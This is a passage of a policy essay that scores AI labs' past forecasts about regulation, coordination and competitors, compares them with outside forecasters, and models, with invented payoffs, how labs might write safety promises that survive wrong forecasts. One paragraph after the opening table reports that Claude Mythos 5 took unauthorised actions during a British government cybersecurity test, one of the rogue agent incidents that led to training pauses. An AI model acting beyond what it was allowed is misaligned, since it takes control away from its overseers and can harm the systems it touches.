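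| Government | Anthropic, September 2023 | Laws would draw on safety frameworks | No date | Hope | Several laws require frameworks | Yes | From 2025 | Weaker |
| Government | Anthropic, September 2023 | Governments would help with the hardest safeguards | At the highest thresholds | Hope | No such help | No | Still open | Not at all |
| Government | Anthropic, July 2024 | A narrower California bill would win wider support | No date | Prediction | SB 53 became law | Yes | September 2025 | As expected |
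| Government | OpenAI, August 2024 | Washington would handle frontier safety | No date | Implied by opposing SB 1047 | No federal safety law | No | Still open | Mostly voluntary steps |
| Government | Amodei, August 2024 | Congress would not act in time | No date | Doubt | No federal safety law | Yes | So far | As expected |
| Government | OpenAI, August 2024 | States would create a patchwork of laws | No date | Warning | Three similar state laws | In part | By 2026 | Weaker |
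| Government | Amodei, October 2024 | Democracies would jointly deny China advanced chips | No date | Assumed by his plan | Washington allowed sales of stronger chips | No | Still open | Not at all |
| Coordination | Partnership on AI founders, September 2016 | Rivals would develop good practices together | No date | Promise | Talks and a few joint projects | In part | By 2019 | Weaker |
| Coordination | Hassabis, March 2022 | Researchers would pause and join forces near the danger zone | Near the danger zone | Something he imagined | No joint pause | No | Still open | Not at all |
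| Coordination | OpenAI, May 2023 | Leading projects would coordinate in time | Before superintelligence | Implied by carrying on | Talks, but no shared limit | No | Still open | Talks only |
| Coordination | Amodei, January 2026 | Nobody could persuade authoritarian states to stop | No date | "I don't see how" | Talks with China, no limits | Yes | So far | As expected |
| Competitors | OpenAI, April 2018 | A late race would leave too little time for safety | Late in development | Concern | A race, and a breach that fits the warning | Probably | By 2026 | Hard to measure |
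| Competitors | OpenAI, February 2019 | Few developers would release copies of GPT-2 at first | "At first" | Expectation | No full-size copy for about six months | Yes | On time | As expected |
| Competitors | Anthropic, September 2023 | Rivals would adopt similar frameworks | No date | Hope | OpenAI and Google DeepMind did | Yes | Within months | Weaker |
| Competitors | Seoul signatories, May 2024 | Every signatory would publish a framework | February 2025 | Promise | 12 of 20 did | In part | 12 roughly on time | Weaker |
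| Competitors | Karnofsky, February 2026 | No leading lab would slow much because of a safety policy | No date | Plain belief | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | In part | By August 2026 | Disputed |

The verdict on Karnofsky takes account of a pause that Anthropic disclosed around the start of September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic therefore paused as well, although its statements in August had suggested that it carried on while OpenAI paused. But Karnofsky's forecast was about pauses caused by a safety policy, and incidents prompted both companies' pauses.

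### An illustrative Brier score

In twelve of the seventeen forecasts, the lab wanted the outcome it expected. The other five are warnings or doubts: two from Amodei, about Congress and authoritarian states; two from OpenAI, about a regulatory patchwork and a race; and one from Karnofsky, about other labs.

None of the twelve hopeful forecasts came with a probability, so scoring them requires assuming one, first 0.6 for each and then 0.8. Only a plain "yes" in the table counts as 1, and forecasts with no deadline in the original text are given one of early December 2026. Four forecasts succeed on these terms: the delay in copying GPT-2, the spread of frameworks to rivals, the spread of frameworks into law, and support for a narrower bill in California.

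At 0.6: (4 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) / 12 = (0.64 + 2.88) / 12 ≈ 0.29

At 0.8: (4 × 0.2² + 8 × 0.8²) / 12 = (0.16 + 5.12) / 12 = 0.44

Both scores are worse than the 0.25 that someone would earn by answering 0.5 every time. Other reasonable choices give quite different results.

| Forecasts scored | Successes | Score at 0.6 | Score at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hopeful forecasts | 4 of 12 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
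| The same, with "in part" counted as 1 | 7 of 12 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| The same, with overlapping forecasts merged | 3 of 8 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Hopeful, about government | 2 of 6 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Hopeful, about coordination | 0 of 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Hopeful, about competitors | 2 of 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Pessimistic forecasts | 3 of 5 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The result depends heavily on which forecasts are included. At 0.8, the labs' forecasts about competitors score slightly better than a coin toss, while those about coordination score very poorly. The pessimistic forecasts did better than the optimistic ones, but there are only five pessimistic forecasts, and this comparison counts the Charter's "probably" as a success.

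Overlap among the forecasts hardly changes the averages, but it weakens the evidence. Three of the disappointments needed the federal government to act, two more needed the leading developers to slow down together, and two of the successes rest largely on SB 53. Merging each group leaves eight forecasts. If all twelve had been independent and each had a 0.6 chance of success, four or fewer would have succeeded about 6% of the time. For three or fewer out of eight, the figure is 17%, which is too high to prove overconfidence. With a 0.8 chance each, the figures are below 0.1% and about 1%, so anyone who read the labs' hopes as 80% predictions was almost certainly reading too much into them.

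A single probability applied to every forecast would have scored best at one third, which earns 0.22. A lab could have written all of these sentences while privately giving each of its hopes a one-in-three chance, and it would have been well calibrated.

### Where the labs were too hopeful and too gloomy

Labs were right that governments would write existing practice into law. They were wrong, or at least early, in expecting governments to take over the burden or do what no company could. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Twelve days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even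 introduce a joint bill before the election. The labs' errors about government were mostly optimistic, but OpenAI was too pessimistic when it warned of a patchwork of state laws, because it underestimated how closely the states would copy one another.

Forecasts of coordination did worst, and the ones that were wrong were all too optimistic. Competitors met and exchanged information, but they did not accept a common limit, the part of Hassabis's and OpenAI's hopes that would have required them to give something up. Amodei's doubt about authoritarian states has held up so far, though it is less than a year old and nobody has seriously tested it.

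The labs knew most about their competitors, and their forecasts about them were more accurate as a result. Anthropic correctly expected other labs to copy its framework, and OpenAI correctly expected a short period of restraint over GPT-2. But they overestimated how much competitors would copy, and Karnofsky probably underestimated the chance that competitors would slow down.

### Which patterns survive

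In the table, labs' forecasts about publication duties held up better than their forecasts about binding limits. Four of the hopeful forecasts were about publishing frameworks or passing laws that mainly require disclosure. Three came true and the fourth did in part. Another three needed someone to limit AI development or chip sales, and all three failed. California's output in 2025 also fits the pattern, since *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* counts four AI transparency bills signed in less than a month. But the successes are weak evidence of foresight, because labs were already publishing frameworks and asking for disclosure laws, which helped bring about what they predicted.

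Only the Seoul promise had a calendar deadline, and twelve of its twenty signatories roughly met it. Regulation feels late because people remember the mood of 2023, but the labs never said when it would come. The record therefore also doesn't support the idea that the labs got the direction right and the timing wrong.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts followed the political mood. Five of the twelve hopeful forecasts date from May to September 2023, when senators were inviting proposals, and both forecasts from early 2026 are pessimistic. But in its August 2024 letter, OpenAI expressed trust in Washington and distrust of the states, which looks more like a lobbying position than a mood. And people outside the labs gave low probabilities in 2023, so the mood didn't make everyone hopeful.

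### How outside forecasters did

In spring 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, brought together about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. Five or six people answered a typical question. The median forecast was a 15% chance of limits on computing power by 2027, and a 16% chance of a treaty by 2030 in which the United States and China would open large training runs to each other. It was higher, at 50%, for three of the largest labs jointly committing to constrain development or deployment before 2027. In September 2026 the heads of several labs separately endorsed pacing, which falls short of a joint commitment, and only a few weeks remain before the deadline.

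Larger groups answered similar questions online. Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) and Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) both opened the day after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) was about a broad halt to large training runs, and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2025) was about security rules. The research organisation RAND ran a similar forecast on Congress, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*.

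Users of Manifold, a site that mostly uses play money, bet on California's bills. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* shows the odds on SB 1047, and its *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* shows those on the following year's legislation. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows a June 2026 price from the betting exchange Kalshi, for a market that would settle if any of four labs paused training or development for safety reasons.

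| Question | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report large training runs by 2026 | Metaculus workshop | 15% | Yes, in October 2023 | 0.72 |
| Licences to train large models before 2026 | Metaculus | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Joint statement by labs before 2026 | Metaculus | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Halt to all training above some size before 2026 | Metaculus | 2.5% | No | Under 0.01 |
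| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold | 26% | No | 0.07 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| US law on AI model cybersecurity before 2026 | Metaculus | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| US law regulating AI before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | No | Under 0.01 |
| Safety pause by a leading lab before 2027 | Solflare | 13% | Yes, by August 2026 | 0.76 |

These nine average 0.21, better than the labs' hopeful forecasts on either reading. The comparison somewhat favors the outsiders, because they could update their estimates as deadlines approached. RAND's 1%, for example, was the crowd's last estimate before the question closed. Forecasters on Metaculus have done better on technical questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average of 0.146 for a 2019 tournament about AI research, though many of the tournament's questions were still unresolved.

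Nearly four-fifths of the outsiders' total error comes from two events they forecast badly: Biden imposing the reporting duty by executive order, and OpenAI's leaders pausing their own training. Outsiders were good at predicting that legislatures would be slow, but not what a president or chief executive might do at short notice. The forecast by Karnofsky, an insider, had the same weakness.

A more recent panel nearly made a similar miss. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts and forecasters with strong track records between 19 May and 10 June. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at only 25% by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's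 newest models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because the models were already out, but it came much closer than most of the panel had expected so soon.

In March 2026, Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed a 32% chance that federal AI legislation would become law that year. None had passed by early December.

### Why the labs were wrong

Karnofsky's account of the early policies suggests that some of the error was sincere. But the spring 2023 workshop shows that informed people could already see how unlikely strong government action was. Sincere error also can't explain why Anthropic's promise to hold models back stayed in place for at least a year after Karnofsky lost hope of regulation.

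Advocacy explains more of the hopeful wording. People give different answers when researchers ask separately what they want and what they expect. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked 29 European specialists in AI policy both questions in 2024, and found that the panel considered the most desirable measures, such as giving citizens more say, less likely to happen. A lab's public statement usually combines what the lab wants with what it expects. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A document written to win support for a proposal is unlikely to estimate the chance that the proposal will fail.

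If commercial interest were the main cause of the errors, they should favour whatever was profitable at the time, and several do. OpenAI's confidence in the federal government supported its case against a demanding state bill, and Anthropic's pessimism about competitors helped to justify dropping a burdensome promise. Anthropic's hopes in 2023 fit this explanation less well, because they led the company to make that promise. A cynic could answer that the promise required little of the company until its models approached the higher thresholds, and that it helped with recruitment in the meantime.

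Few people could have predicted the Hugging Face breach, which Altman said was the first he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. Within weeks he was talking about pacing. But the 2023 workshop did anticipate the general effect of a shock. Its participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 10% without a moderate AI catastrophe and 30% with one, and thought such a catastrophe 80% likely by 2030. (Their threshold was low, an event bad enough for a senior official of a major power to express concern publicly.) Surprise therefore explains why attitudes changed in the summer of 2026 better than it explains the failed forecasts of 2023 and 2024. For example, the change of president that undid Biden's order followed a scheduled election.

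Advocacy mixed with sincere optimism seems to best explain the labs' hopes in 2023. Commercial interest seems to explain more about which forecasts they later kept, dropped or replaced. This judgment is based on public texts, and private ones could overturn it. The most useful evidence would be probabilities that lab leaders wrote down before the outcome. If those probabilities matched their public tone, the leaders were simply wrong. Lower probabilities would suggest advocacy, and probabilities that changed whenever the company's plans did would suggest commercial interest. Budgets would also help, since a lab that really expected a licensing law would have paid people to prepare for it.

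Lawsuits are the most likely source of such documents. Musk's case against OpenAI has already made early emails from OpenAI's founders public. The antitrust suit over the slowdown could make internal records from 2026 public if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

Statements against interest are the next best evidence, but it isn't always obvious which ones qualify. The legal speed limit Amodei requested would restrict Anthropic, though it would also restrict his competitors and might preserve Anthropic's position. Karnofsky's admission that he felt heavy pressure to find Anthropic's models below the thresholds is better evidence, because it embarrasses his employer and doesn't obviously benefit him.

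## Writing policies that depend on what others will do

A lab can sincerely make a promise and later break it because it misjudged what governments or competitors would do. Better forecasts would help, but a lab can also write promises it can keep even if its forecasts are wrong.

### How a wrong forecast breaks a promise

In a hypothetical example, a lab loses 10 units if it alone adopts a set of safeguards, because some customers and researchers leave for less careful rivals. If a law also requires the safeguards of those rivals, the lab loses only 2 units. A lab that gives the law a probability of p therefore has an expected loss of 2p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 8p.

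If the lab will accept an expected loss of at most 6, it keeps its promise only while p is at least 0.5. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 4.4, so the lab keeps the promise. If the lab later lowers p to 0.2, the expected loss rises to 8.4 and the lab drops the promise, even though it cares about safety as much as before. People who had read only the promise would have no warning, because it didn't include p.

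The lab could instead split the promise. It would commit unconditionally to the safeguards that would cost it 6 if it acted alone, and add the rest once the law passes. Its costs would be 6 without the law and 2 with it, both within its limit. The drawback is weaker protection while the lab acts alone.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which compares rules for slowing a lab down, treats a promise as a guarantee if it holds at every value of the unknown quantity that its maker can't rule out. The unknown there is how productive safety research will be, but the test works equally well for p, the chance of a US licensing law. The split promise passes, while the original passes only if the lab can rule out values of p below 0.5, and outside forecasters put p far lower than that.

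### When pacing together pays

If safeguards slow a lab down, its choice also depends on whether its rivals slow down. The table shows one lab's payoffs in a game between two labs. The numbers are again invented.

| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab paces | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the other lab paces with probability p, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better when p is above two thirds. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p at every possible value of p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and only a change in the payoffs can make pacing the better choice.

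Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give the general form of this calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), along with five factors that make cooperation more likely. The factors are trust, which is p here, and the four payoffs. In the first version of the game, changing any one payoff by one unit in favor of cooperation lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half.

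| Change | What might cause it |
|---|---|
| Pacing together is worth 5 instead of 4 | Labs share safety research that improves both their products |
| Pacing alone is worth 1 instead of 0 | Customers pay more for the safer product |
| Racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3 | Fines or lawsuits for a lab that cuts corners |
| Racing together is worth 1 instead of 2 | Labs realise that a race is more dangerous than they thought |

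The second row matches the earlier example about the 2026 slowdown, where a lab that paced alone still got 1.

Askell and colleagues think that modeling the game as a single round makes cooperation look harder than it is, because labs that interact repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating. But they point out that very rapid progress would make the real situation more like a single round. Trust can also be self-reinforcing, because a lab that visibly trusts a rival less gives the rival a reason to trust it less.

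### Do all the labs want to pace?

Both versions of the game assume that each lab would rather pace together than race together. Holden Karnofsky doubts that every lab would, and he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that some companies don't believe in the risks. He thought that even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, and that the slowdown would come mainly from having fewer people working on it.

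Game theorists call a situation a deadlock when players would rather all race than all hold back. The difference between a deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma matters to anyone drafting a policy, because every lab in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a rule that bound them all, but in a deadlock the labs that want to race would lobby against it.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Suppose winning the race to superintelligence is worth W to a developer, a catastrophe is worth −D, and a joint pause is worth 0. A developer that builds alone and has a probability q of causing a catastrophe can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than a joint pause whenever q is above W/(W + D). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Above it, each side wants to pause as long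 as the other does, as in the first version of the game. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more.

The calculation depends on what each developer believes and values, which is also the subject of Karnofsky's objection. A developer who thinks a catastrophe would be just as bad as winning would be good needs q to be above 50%. One reader added that a lab leader who hopes AI will cure ageing may value winning very highly, because the leader could die before a delayed cure arrives.

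In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) wondered how hard coordination could be when Sam Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei all said that AI posed a huge risk. She didn't feel they were "bringing their A game". Five months later all four endorsed pacing, so she was right that they could agree in public. But in December they still had no common limit, and Karnofsky's argument applies to companies that would refuse one. A policy that depends on what "competitors" do should therefore name them, because a condition that four worried labs could meet may be impossible to meet if it also covers a fifth that wants to race.

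### Drafting options and how each can fail

Labs have several ways to write a promise that depends on other people. The wording in the table is invented.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral minimum | "We will keep these safeguards whatever others do." | The lab can set it too low to matter |
| Escape clause | "We may relax this safeguard if a named rival releases a comparable model without it." | The lab benefits from deciding that the clause applies |
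| Competitor-contingent commitment | "We will pace once these three labs do." | Every lab can wait for the others |
| Expiry or review date | "This promise ends in December 2028 unless we renew it." | The date may come too late, or the lab may let the promise lapse |
| Stated default | "If Congress has passed no audit law by then, we will keep paying for our own audits." | Legislators may feel less need to act |
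| Published probability | "We think there is a 40% chance of such a law." | The lab may choose a number that suits its lobbying |
| Outside verification | "An independent body will check this and publish its findings." | The lab may withhold the evidence that matters |

A unilateral minimum is the most reliable of these because it doesn't require a forecast. Karnofsky compares it to campaigns that pressed food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. He told Wiblin that companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap, and that they kept perhaps half or more of the pledges. GovAI suggests that Anthropic make more promises of this kind, such as minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or board approval for any model above a certain capability level.

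Safety measures that let labs keep racing have limits, though. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race without restrictions, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab must spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but may otherwise race, the chance falls to 53.6%. If a common rule slows them all to the pace that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow only partway, so most of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages.

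An escape clause lets a lab make a stronger promise than it could keep in every circumstance. In his 2024 primer on if-then commitments, quoted in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky proposed escape clauses because he thought nobody could enforce safety rules completely and partial enforcement might penalise responsible developers. But GovAI points out that if a lab may proceed when it adds little risk, it has an incentive to understate the risk it adds. OpenAI's clause has this problem. A lab could reduce this incentive by tying the clause to a public event, such as a named rival's release, and letting an outsider decide whether the event has happened.

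The table's example of a competitor-contingent commitment would fail if all four labs adopted it, because each would be waiting for the other three. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, avoided this with a participation threshold. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven governments that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals. A government could therefore sign without committing to act alone. Nearly every country eventually took part, as Gan (2026) notes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Labs could set a start date that applies only if enough of them have signed by then, though in the United States such an agreement would carry antitrust risks.

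Alaga and Schuett propose a different trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a failed test for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research, and the others pause related work when they learn of the failure. The developers analyse the danger, take precautions and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after incidents involving their own models. Under this scheme, one company's failed test would have stopped related work at both. However, the scheme needs a test that a model clearly fails, and Anthropic went a long time without a clear answer from its biological tests.

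### Dates, defaults and probabilities

A review date would have prompted the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments to reconsider them when no law followed, but drafters still have to choose the date. Gan's model of a pause between two countries shows how a date could come too late. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the later a country secretly restarted its research, the faster it would catch up. In his example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it restarted two years later.

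The less time there is to react, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause, so they no longer have a reason to continue it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the beginning. These figures also rest on invented payoffs. But if the pattern is right, a pause that looks stable in its first year may be unstable in its third, and the countries should review it before then.

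A policy's default matters most when it's unclear whether the condition for changing it has been met. GovAI notes that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards and let the company lower them if competitors lagged. Version 3.0 begins with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do so or if Anthropic has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches might produce the same safeguards. But when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, the old policy keeps the strong safeguards in place, while the new one keeps the weaker ones.

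Published probabilities would have helped people who relied on Anthropic's earlier promise. If the lab in the cost example had published its estimate of 0.7 and its breaking point of 0.5, outsiders would have known how far the estimate could fall before the lab abandoned the promise. Annual updates would have warned them as the estimate fell, and even badly calibrated numbers would have shown that the lab was changing its mind. In Anthropic's case, the warning could have come at least a year before the rewrite. A lab should commit to the dates of its updates in advance, because otherwise it may stop publishing when the numbers become embarrassing.

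### What outside verification can change

Verification can make pacing worthwhile. In the version of the game where racing alone is worth 5, a lab never paces. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race early two times in three, and the other lab then starts racing too, so each gets 2. The average payoff from racing while the other lab paces falls from 5 to 3 (⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 2), and the average payoff from pacing while the other lab races rises from 0 to about 1.3 (⅔ × 2). A lab should now pace if it thinks the other lab is at least 40% likely to do the same.

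Anyone verifying an agreement also has to check the right things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how countries might check an agreement to restrict the size of training runs. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that if an agreement covers only computing power, better data and algorithms will still bring progress, so inspectors may also have to check what researchers are working on. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, anyone checking a pause that moves computing power into safety must confirm that dedicated capabilities research has stopped and that the computing power assigned to safety is really used for safety research. METR's staff couldn't check the split between safety and capabilities computing at Anthropic, even with unusually good access.

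Giving competing AI teams more information about their abilities can raise the risk of disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can skimp on precautions to finish first. A team's score is its ability minus its level of safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's level of safety is also its chance of avoiding disaster. For two teams whose abilities vary as much as their precautions can, and who consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the paper's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither knows how able either team is, and 67% if both know everything. The risk is higher with full information because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Hostility between teams matters more than information. If two fully informed teams mind losing only half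 as much, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%.

The teams in this model can't make agreements, so it doesn't show that verification is dangerous. But it suggests that an inspector should tell competitors whether a lab has kept its promise without revealing how close the race is. That is harder when the promise is to limit capability. The loss scores that OpenAI and Anthropic have published may help them agree on a limit, but until they do, each company can also use the scores to judge how hard it must compete.

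### Inspections in the nuclear and chemical industries

Two American industries have tried to police themselves. Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect plants and spread good practice. Chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in the 1980s, after the disaster at Bhopal in India. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. They suggest this may be because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful penalties.

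The White House Accord looks more like the chemical programme, because no regulator backs its auditors. The Illinois law is closer to the nuclear scheme, since the state can fine developers that break its rules. But AI labs have much more to gain from cheating than nuclear operators did, because they are racing one another to build a machine that might make the others irrelevant. If anything, this difference strengthens the case for penalties in AI.

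### Does candour weaken the case for regulation?

A lab that admits it doesn't expect a law may make the law less likely. Legislators could decide that the cause is hopeless, or that the lab isn't serious. Karnofsky considered this risk when Anthropic rewrote its policy. He thought regulators might dismiss the company's recommendations as empty talk, since it wasn't going to follow them alone, or might conclude that they couldn't leave safety to companies. He thought both conclusions were largely true and didn't want to keep a misleading policy to stop regulators from reaching them.

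I.M.J. McInnis, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that developers help create political will, so Anthropic should be loudly telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. This is a good argument for campaigning harder, which GovAI also thinks follows from Anthropic's own reasoning, but it doesn't justify overstating the odds. Developers can campaign while being open about their doubts, as Amodei did in 2024 when he argued for a state law partly on the basis of his doubts about Congress.

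Pessimism about competitors is riskier to publish. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that endorsing the logic of a race makes others less willing to make sacrifices. In the first version of the game, if one lab announces that it gives its rival only a 30% chance of pacing, the rival can infer that the lab will race, so it races too. A lab can limit the damage by adding an offer, such as "We think it is unlikely that they will pace, but we will if they do." The forecast is just as honest, and the offer gives the rival reason to think its own restraint would be worthwhile.

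Optimism can also weaken the case for a law. Legislators who read that a lab will keep its safeguards "until regulation arrives" may reasonably assume that the safeguards are secure and the law is coming. A more candid lab might write that it wants a law requiring independent audits by the end of 2028, that it puts the chance of one at 30%, and that without one it will keep its own auditor but stop delaying models its rivals have already matched. Some legislators would take this as a threat, but they would know which safeguard they could lose by waiting, and when.
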